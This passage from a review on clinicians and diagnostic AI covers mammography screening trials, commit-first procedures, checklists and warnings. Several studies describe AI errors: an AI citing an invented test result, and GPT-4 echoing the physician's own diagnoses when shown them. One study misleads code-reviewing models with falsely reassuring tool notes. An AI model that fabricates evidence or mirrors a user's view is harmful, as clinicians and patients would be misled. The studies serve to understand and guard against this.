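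In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist who merely gave the AI too little weight would still do better with it than without it. The AI can make a reading worse because the radiologist counts the same evidence twice. They conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to both together, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly. Their AI used only the image. An LLM that also reads the history and test results will have even more evidence in common with the doctor, so its agreement should count for less than its accuracy suggests.

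Agreement can also make people ignore a right answer in front of them. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams. Each team answered a question, saw two AIs' answers, and then made a final choice. Overall, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer only 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time.

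Gor and colleagues call the first effect confirmation bias, but it may be more reasonable than that name suggests. When one AI agrees with a team and the other disagrees, the team's answer has a two-to-one majority. The second effect fits Kim and colleagues' finding, because two AIs that agree may be making the same mistake. If the 64.5% and the 3.9% are shares of the same kind of opportunity, the first situation can account for at most 6% of them. The participants were quiz players rather than doctors, though they were experts at the task and had something to lose.

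### AI as one of two mammogram readers

Breast screening avoids some of these problems because the programme's rules determine who reads an image and what happens when readers disagree. It also provides the strongest evidence that AI can do part of a second reader's job.

The largest completed randomized trial is Sweden's MASAI, with 105,934 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, then two radiologists read those scoring 10 and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5%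 of the women without cancer in both groups. Reading work fell by 44%, according to Sánchez.

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more *interval cancers*, which are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse.

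Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, an increase of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early is a benefit. Others might never have caused symptoms. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how many of the 1.2 belong to each group.

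MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's marks, so it did not test the AI as an independent reader. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer because its radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. The researchers compared different combinations of readers on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus the AI found more cancers than two radiologists, so the AI must have caught some that both had missed.

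Larger but less controlled studies suggest the same conclusion. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from Denmark's national programme and from PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women.

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Chose one or two readers and marked findings | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Supported radiologists in routine screening | 6.7 and 5.7 |
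| National programme, Denmark | Supported double reading | 8.2 and 7.0 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supported a single reader | 5.70 and 5.01 |

These results should not be averaged into a single effect of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advised against using this pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions.

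A more accurate AI is not necessarily a better partner, even here. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same product on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share stayed at about 45%, so the new version improved only on cancers that the programme was already catching. Still, 45% is a large share, given that only about a tenth of MASAI's mammograms went to two readers and that many interval cancers leave no visible sign at screening.

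A much larger British trial, EDITH, will test replacing the second human reader of mammograms with AI. It is preparing to recruit and will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't relieve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

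## Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, so the AI could not sway them. A clinician who consults an LLM on her own can get some of the same protection by writing down her diagnosis before she looks at the AI's. This commit-first procedure takes little effort, is easy to explain, and is now recommended to clinicians, but three experiments with clinicians give it surprisingly little support.

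### The procedure and the reasons for it

The clinician works through the case with the AI's answer hidden and records a diagnosis, preferably with her confidence in it. The software then shows her the AI's diagnosis. If the two differ, she goes back to the evidence and either keeps or changes her diagnosis. In the strictest version, the AI also answers without seeing what she wrote.

Recording a diagnosis first is mainly meant to prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one meets. In Qazi's planted-error trial, for example, the AI diagnosed a woman with drooping eyelids as having ALS. A doctor who starts from that diagnosis will probably look for signs of ALS, such as muscle weakness. If the doctor has already written "myasthenia gravis" because of the antibodies, they have evidence for their own diagnosis that the AI's answer doesn't explain.

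Recording a diagnosis first should also keep the doctor from repeating the AI's errors, and a second opinion adds little without that independence. It lets her see when she and the AI disagree, which she might never discover if she read its answer first. When the two diagnoses differ, she knows that at least one is wrong.

Recording a diagnosis first does not prevent errors that doctors would make without the AI. In the Madrid consultations, physicians' first diagnoses matched 40% of the AI's wrong suggestions even when the suggestions were hidden. Committing first would not have stopped those errors, and it might have entrenched them, because each doctor would have recorded the wrong diagnosis and then seen the AI agree. People also dislike reversing their decisions, so recording a diagnosis could make it easier to reject the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice.

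### From the laboratory to the clinic

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people who were not experts in the task decide before seeing an AI's advice. They also tested other forms of cognitive forcing, such as making people ask for the AI's answer or wait for it to load. Participants followed the AI's wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, according to *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), which also reviews similar work. But cognitive forcing took extra time, and it lowered people's trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it. Of two other experiments with lay participants, one found that deciding first improved predictions only marginally, and the other found no detectable difference.

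The advice has nevertheless reached doctors. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, advises clinicians to form their own view of a case before turning to AI, and wants developers to design software that lets them do so. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes what is apparently the same review as arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. But Zöller's comparison suggested that doctors and LLMs often fail on different cases, so their errors can partly cancel when each answers independently. The errors are more likely to add up when one has already seen the other's answer, which is a good argument for Brode's advice.

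In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described working out their own ideas first and then using an LLM to check or challenge them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That is a sensible aim, but interviews are weak evidence that anyone achieves it. Few people who adopt a wrong answer feel persuaded at the time, and a doctor who hasn't recorded a diagnosis can easily revise it without noticing.

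### Veterinary radiologists and a good AI

Fogliato and colleagues ran the first of the three experiments with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave a percentage for every finding and added a red flag at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their findings first, then saw the output and could revise them. The researchers counted a finding as truly present if at least half of 10 to 13 other radiologists had reported it.

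| | AI shown with the X-ray | Findings recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, so that the right answer is fairly certain.

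The radiologists who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Committing first seems to have made them less influenced by the AI but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the figures in the table are accurate, commit-first raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. By the formula given at the start, it would reduce errors only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. But the accuracy differences are small enough to be chance, and neither group was clearly more accurate overall (91% with the AI shown at once, 90% with commit-first).

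The red flags give better evidence of anchoring. A finding that the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Those who recorded their own diagnosis first reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15. They had made nearly all of those decisions before any flag appeared, so about 15 points of the jump presumably came from the findings above the threshold being easier to see. The remaining 13 or so seem to be the effect of the flag.

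Recording a diagnosis first removed that effect, largely because it removed almost all of the AI's influence. The eight radiologists made 10,560 decisions and changed 70 after seeing the AI's output. They switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, compared with 28% in the simulated tasks that Cabitza's team combined. With so few changes, their final accuracy of 90% must be within a percentage point of what they would have achieved without the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

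Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reconsidering a finished decision takes effort. That seems likely here, since a radiologist who had just answered 33 questions about one image would have had to reconsider some of them. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average, but those who answered before seeing the AI's output were much less likely to say that the AI had made them faster.

The result about colleagues counts more heavily against the idea that committing first exposes disagreement. For each finding, the radiologists could say that they would want a colleague's opinion in a real case. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those shown the AI's output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had recorded a diagnosis first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. Those who recorded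 a diagnosis first had already made up their minds, and they seem to have assumed that the AI was wrong when it disagreed.

When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the pattern reversed. Radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis first wanted a colleague's opinion 3% of the time, compared with 1% for the others, so committing first may have made them slightly less reassured by the AI's agreement. That would be a benefit, because people readily count the same evidence twice. But requests for a colleague were rare, some radiologists never made any, and those who did could ask without disturbing anyone.

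The AI also influenced radiologists mainly on minor findings. When the AI flagged a finding that was not urgent, 76% of the radiologists' decisions agreed with it if they saw the flag at once, and 65% if they had recorded their own diagnosis first. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked more carefully at anything that could kill the dog, in which case recording a diagnosis first made the least difference for the most serious errors. They worked from one image per animal with no history. An LLM that argues for its diagnosis might also be harder to dismiss than the percentage and red triangle they saw.

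### Physicians and GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial using an LLM and written cases about human patients, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians up to six cases in an hour, the same ones Goh's team had used when GPT-4 barely helped. This time, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the physician's, point out where the two agreed or disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

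In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could use its answer from the start. In the commit-first group, 43 physicians first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference works. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and revised their answers if they wanted to. Two physicians graded all the answers without knowing their source. The AI-first group scored 85%, the commit-first group 82%, and GPT-4 alone 87%.

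The 75% that Everett and colleagues report for physicians without AI is the commit-first group's own score before seeing the AI's response. Using each physician as her own baseline makes the comparison efficient, but the measured gain also includes any improvement that came from simply looking at the case again. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second look raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI therefore made some answers worse even though the physicians had already committed to them.

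The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points, which is less likely to be chance. An early answer from the AI may be more persuasive, as Everett and colleagues suspect. If the AI is usually right, anchoring on its answer would then raise the score, so this result doesn't necessarily count against commit-first.

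A trial with a mostly accurate AI therefore provides little evidence about how physicians handle wrong answers. Suppose the AI were wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and commit-first halved the share of wrong answers that physicians accepted, from 60% to 30%. That would be an excellent result for a safeguard, but it would prevent only 3 errors per 100 cases. If physicians also rejected 3 more of the 90 right answers, overall accuracy would not improve. Everett and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed such a benefit even without the offsetting loss. They planted no errors and did not report separately on cases where GPT-4 was wrong. Their trial shows that either order can help physicians who have a good AI, but not which order protects them from a wrong answer.

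In this trial, the AI listed all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases when it answered second, against 3% of 29 when it answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The AI's instructions when it answered second told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. The sample came from only two of the vignettes, and another LLM judged whether two diagnoses were the same, but neither limitation easily explains such a wide gap in diagnoses.

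Everett's version of commit-first thus kept the AI from influencing the doctor's initial diagnosis but let that diagnosis influence the AI's answer. In the commit-first group, 97% of physicians said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, though some of the AI's agreement only repeated what they had told it. Doctors can prevent this by recording the diagnosis where the AI can't read it, such as in the patient's notes or on a separate form, until the AI has answered. Bihorac suggests that hospitals buying a diagnostic tool ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's.

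Even in a supervised session, six of the 43 physicians in the commit-first group did not always follow the procedure. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. When the researchers excluded those six, commit-first took 92 seconds longer per case than AI-first, which took roughly ten and a half minutes. A busy clinician would have more reason than these physicians to skip recording a diagnosis first.

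### An AI that gets steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three experiments built around wrong answers. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But the researchers had written its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

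Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and revise. This is a nearly ideal test of committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, because the first answer was on record, there was a single yes-or-no question, and participants could keep or change their answer with one click.

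Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer made no difference to accuracy overall. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who recorded a diagnosis first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The commit-first group did worse, but the gap is weak evidence that the procedure does harm. Scores varied a lot between participants, and with 24 people in each group, the spread that Schlicker and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 points. Their significant test result shows that the difference between the groups changed from block to block, but it doesn't establish that the difference in the last block is real. The interval does make it unlikely that commit-first gave substantial protection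 in that block, because even its most favorable end is a benefit of only about 2 points against an AI that was always wrong.

Anchoring on the AI's answer can't explain the failure, since these participants had already given their own. Their initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, and from the second block onwards unaided answers were more accurate than answers given with the AI. Participants must therefore often have given up right answers they had already committed to.

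Schlicker and colleagues' explanation is that participants in the commit-first group seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, as it contradicted them more and more often. Their confidence in their first answers had fallen noticeably by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI had fallen noticeably only by the fourth. The researchers call this explanation exploratory, and the evidence for it is limited. It depends on which rating fell first, since the total drops were nearly the same size. Between the first and last blocks, average confidence across both groups fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03.

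The account is still plausible, because it was reasonable for participants to defer to the AI, given what they had been told. Suppose someone judges 75% of heart sounds correctly on her own, believes the AI judges 96% correctly, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. She should expect that only she will be right in 0.75 × 0.04 = 3% of cases, and only the AI in 0.25 × 0.96 = 24%. When they disagree, she should therefore expect the AI to be right eight times out of nine, whether or not she wrote down her answer first.

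She could have noticed a problem by counting how often she disagreed with the AI. By the same numbers, if the AI were as accurate as advertised, she should expect to disagree with it in 27% of cases, and the chance of seven or more disagreements in ten cases would be less than 1%. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, so she would have disagreed with it whenever she was right, or about 75% of the time. From that count, she should conclude that either the AI or she was less accurate than expected.

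After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 41.7% of those who had seen the AI's answer first and 33.3% of those who had recorded their own diagnosis first. Recording a diagnosis first made each disagreement with the AI visible, but participants saw the disagreements one at a time and nobody told them who had been right. A computer comparing the participants' first answers with the AI's could easily have detected the change. The recorded answers may therefore be more useful to whoever monitors the AI than to the clinicians who give them.

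The experiment has limits. Of the 48 participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students, though Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or boredom could have added to the decline. The mismatched pictures arrived at the same time as the drop to 0%, which makes the last block hard to interpret. Participants had only a recording and three facts about the patient, whereas a doctor who doubts a murmur in a clinic can examine the patient again or order an ultrasound scan. A real fault is also likely to be much subtler than an AI going from 90% to 0% within an hour, and so should be harder to notice.

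### Withholding the AI's answer

If clinicians abandon correct diagnoses even after recording them, a more drastic option is to never show them the AI's answer. The AI could instead prompt them for the information it is most uncertain about and combine that information itself.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this *subtask delegation* outside medicine. Members of an online panel worked on questions ranging from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and gave the participant those where its confidence was below 80%. It then assembled a final answer from its own replies and the participant's. For comparison, other participants saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole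 question, with explanations.

On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. With the two suggested answers, they were right 38.3% of the time, slightly more than the AI alone at 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, so the suggestions did not clearly help people catch the AI's mistakes.

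Delegation did worse overall. Final answers were right 26.3% of the time, slightly below the rate for people working alone, although the paper's introduction describes the method as an improvement. Results varied widely by task. On reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.3%, because a question about a long text divides easily into smaller questions about parts of it. On graduate-level science, it fell from 36.1% to 16.7%. On the suspicious-behaviour questions, delegation never produced a right answer. The model had divided the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions, and none of them addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

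That failure would be serious in diagnosis. An AI that attributed a red, painful leg to cellulitis might ask the doctor about fever and broken skin but not about recent surgery, immobility or the contraceptive pill. The doctor could answer every question correctly and still contribute to a missed clot, without ever seeing a diagnosis to object to. The evidence is thin, with at most a few dozen questions in each category and no medical experts. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants could see the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions, so it is unclear how much delegation hid from them. But any version of delegation relies on the AI to identify the right questions and its own uncertainty, and AI models are not dependable at either.

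An AI can also withhold its answer and ask the doctor to explain their reasoning. Bihorac describes a trial with fourth-year medical students in China, in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their thinking. A week after the researchers took the tools away, the students tackled one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. The analysis left out about a fifth of the randomized students, and a single case is a narrow test. The trial also measured what students learned, not whether questioning would protect a practising doctor from a wrong answer. Withholding the AI's diagnosis keeps a wrong one from misleading the doctor, but it also withholds correct diagnoses the doctor would never have thought of.

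### Commit-first for a model that uses a tool

An LLM can be in the clinician's position when it has to decide whether to believe another program. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an automatic code checker. They rewrote some of the notes to include either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

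The models handled false assurances and false alarms very differently. A model called deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms did no harm and even made it better at recognising safe code. When told that a check was missing, the model looked for it and found it, but it usually accepted assurances without looking. It could have caught most of the false ones, since it refuted 76% of them when the researchers asked it to verify each claim.

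Liu and Gao then tried several remedies, including commit-first, in which the model judged the code before seeing the notes and reconsidered afterward. This raised accuracy by 5 points when the notes were true. It also raised accuracy by about 5 points when the notes gave false assurances, but that was too little to reliably undo the harm from the assurances. A separate step, in which the model checked each claim against the code and then saw a list of the claims that had failed, raised accuracy by 13 points on the same false-assurance examples. Combining the two remedies worked no better than commit-first alone. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, the separate check raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which may have been due to chance. Liu and Gao did not test commit-first on the new pairs.

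The results with code suggest why committing to an answer first also had disappointing results with the heart sounds. A first answer gives the person or the model something to compare with the advice, but when the two differ, it doesn't show which is wrong. Finding out requires checking the advice itself, such as by looking for the electromyogram that the AI cited in the myasthenia case. The comparison is limited because language models are not doctors, and code is easier to check than a patient, since everything the model needs is on the page.

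## Checklists, reflection prompts and warnings

Liu and Gao's code-reading models improved most when a separate step made them check each claim in the notes against the code. A checklist could make a doctor check an AI's diagnosis in the same way. Most medical checklists were not written for that purpose, so their results only partly show whether this would work. Some list actions to carry out, some list diagnoses to consider, and some just prompt the doctor to stop and think again.

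### Lists of actions and lists of diagnoses

The best-known list of actions is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which operating teams use to confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and similar points. In a 2009 trial, eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The trial compared patients before and after the change without randomizing them, so other improvements may have contributed. A later study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the Ontario teams completed the checklist without changing much of what they did, or perhaps it was never as effective as the 2009 trial suggested.

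Surgical checklist items are at least easy to verify, because the patient has either had the antibiotic or not. Diagnosis offers fewer such items, and diagnostic checklists often list diseases instead. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested such a list with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. Another group also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses in front of them. The list included the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, and the researchers had told the students that it might be missing.

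| | Accuracy | Average confidence (10–100) | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or list | 49% | 59 | +10 |
| Prompt to write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 65 | +12 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | +25 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | −2 |

The prompt by itself made no clear difference. The list raised accuracy by 26 points when it contained the right diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was 6 points lower than in the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. Confidence rose by about 10 points whether or not the list contained the right diagnosis, so students whose list lacked it were by far the most overconfident. They also spent the longest on each case.

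Taken at face value, these figures favor lists in general. A gain of 26 points outweighs a loss of 6 as long as the list contains the right diagnosis in more than about 19% of cases, and a list that experienced doctors write for a common complaint should easily exceed that rate.

However, a list that reminds students of a disease doesn't show them whether the patient has it. Students who had only the prompt included the right diagnosis among their candidates in 69% of cases but chose it in just 53%, so forgetting a disease was only part of their problem. Neither kind of help changed how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were.

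An LLM can write a checklist of diagnoses in seconds and fit it to the patient, but the checklist will share the LLM's omissions. Suppose an LLM puts the right diagnosis first in 70 of 100 cases and somewhere on its list in 85. In the 30 cases where its leading diagnosis is wrong, the list contains the right one only 15 times. In the other 15, the doctor is in the same position as Kämmer's students who had the deficient list, and consulting the LLM's list will probably make the doctor more confident. Such omissions were common among the LLMs that Zöller's team tested.

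A list that clinicians wrote in advance for "shortness of breath" fits the patient less closely, but the AI's reading of the case can't have influenced it. It is also unranked, since Kämmer and colleagues put their diagnoses in alphabetical order. An LLM usually puts what it rates as the most likely diagnosis at the top, where a doctor who already suspects that disease will see it and may feel reassured.

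### Prompts to think again

Reflection prompts need no medical content, so a hospital could use the same one for every patient. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one called SLOW. Its letters stand for questions about whether the doctor is sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students, mostly from Britain and Ireland, answered ten online cases written to trigger particular biases. Half of the participants had to complete the SLOW checklist after each case before moving on.

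Participants with the checklist got an average of 2.8 of the ten cases right, and those without it got 3.1. The researchers had hoped the checklist would help participants get about one more case in ten right, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.94 to 0.45) makes a benefit that large unlikely. The trial has serious weaknesses. About three-quarters of the people who started it dropped out or gave unusable answers, and the paper's figures for how many people it recruited and excluded do not add up. Participants who used the checklist took only about 11 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance, and O’Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether they just clicked through it.

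Doctors who tried SLOW in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. The researchers listened to them reason aloud and thought SLOW sometimes led to a safer plan even when the diagnosis stayed wrong, a possible benefit that the trial's scoring would have missed. But a hospital that judged SLOW by asking its doctors would have formed a much more favorable view of it than the trial results supported.

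A more demanding procedure did better. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 61 final-year students in Brazil 12 photographs of skin conditions and gave them 30 seconds to make a first diagnosis. One group then spent three and a half minutes writing down what in the image supported that diagnosis and what counted against it, naming two alternatives, and doing the same for each. The other group did a word puzzle for the same length of time. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

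The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for the others. About half of that gap was there before anyone reflected, when the first group got 46.0% right and the others 40.5%. Between first and final diagnosis, the reflecting students gained 3.8 points and the others lost 2.1, so the benefit of reflection is closer to 6 points than to 11. The researchers also assigned whole teaching groups, rather than individual students, to each condition, so the two sets of students may have differed in other ways.

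Reflection did not clearly improve calibration. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 15 points among students who had reflected and by 20 among those who had not, a difference that could be chance. On the six harder images, the gaps were 37 and 35 points. This matters because a doctor might use her confidence after reflecting to decide whether to look further. At the end, the students estimated how many images they had diagnosed correctly, and among those who had reflected, the estimates were unrelated to the true scores.

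Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies and estimated that reasoning tools can slightly improve diagnostic accuracy. Small gains are worth having when a tool takes little time, but three and a half minutes per diagnosis is a lot in a clinic.

Doctors could apply the Brazilian procedure to an AI's diagnosis. The most useful step would probably be looking for evidence against the diagnosis. Looking for supporting evidence is riskier, because the LLM will already have supplied reasons, and a doctor in a hurry could copy them down and think she had reflected on the case.

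### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

The simplest prompt is an on-screen warning that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments with university students and members of an online panel. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI's suggestion appeared above each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all of the same kind, with fairly similar numbers of dark and light cells.

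In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
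|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 29% | not tested |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments look encouraging, but the benefit almost disappeared in the third, which repeated the second and added a group with no AI. In the second and third experiments combined, people made errors on about 24% of these samples with a warning and 32% without one. People with no AI made errors on 4%, so even on this generous reading, the warning removed less than a third of the additional errors associated with the AI.

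Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. That may be good advice, but their first experiment only weakly supports it, because the two wordings did not produce significantly different error rates.

They also argue that warnings stop people from repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In the third experiment, once the AI was switched off, people who had been warned misclassified 15% of the critical samples, compared with 24% of those who had not been warned and 6% of those who had never had the AI. The difference between warned and unwarned participants was not statistically significant, so this benefit is likewise unproven.

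Warnings may do so little because people already know roughly how often the AI makes errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people with the AI noticed that it made errors, whether or not they had read the warning, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. They still followed it on samples that people without it classified almost perfectly. Clinicians may behave similarly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, mentions research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

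The task was too easy to show what harm a warning might do. Anyone who ignored the AI would have classified nearly every sample correctly, so doubting its correct answers did no harm. In a clinic, an AI sometimes identifies a disease that the doctor has missed, and a warning that made her doubt all its answers equally would lead her to reject some of those correct diagnoses.

### Questions aimed at an AI's mistakes

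A better checklist item would be a check that usually gives a different result when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Several such checks could be based on the AI errors described so far.

| The AI's error | A question for the doctor | When the question won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a finding the patient never had | Where in the record is each finding the AI cites? | The findings are real but the conclusion is wrong |
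| Ignoring a finding | What does this diagnosis leave unexplained? | The doctor also overlooks the finding |
| Lacking a key fact | What have I not told the AI, or not asked the patient? | Nobody thinks of the relevant question |
| Omitting the right disease | Which diseases on our own list for this complaint has the AI left out? | Our list omits it too |
| Repeating the doctor's opinion | Did I tell the AI what I thought? | The AI would have made the same mistake anyway |

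Asking where each cited finding is recorded would have exposed the invented electromyogram in Qazi's planted-error case. Asking what the AI had not been told might have revealed that the patient with the red, painful leg had recently had surgery.

Tracing each finding to the record is probably the best place to start, because whether a finding is there is a matter of fact and a right diagnosis will usually pass. Suppose that a fifth of an AI's wrong answers cite an invented finding and that clinicians would otherwise accept 60% of those answers. If tracing exposed every invented finding, it would lower acceptance of wrong answers by 12 percentage points. Suppose also that clinicians reject one right answer in 200 because they fail to find a result that is in the record. By the formula given earlier, tracing would then reduce errors as long as the AI was right in fewer than 96% of cases, compared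 with 83.3% for the general wariness in the original example. Tracing would not catch the other four-fifths of wrong answers, which cite only genuine findings.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends similar measures, including structured checks for contradictions and a pause for thought whenever the AI's output conflicts with what the clinician sees at the bedside. It also suggests practising on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice. But the pause begins only after the clinician notices a conflict, and a doctor persuaded by the AI may not notice one.

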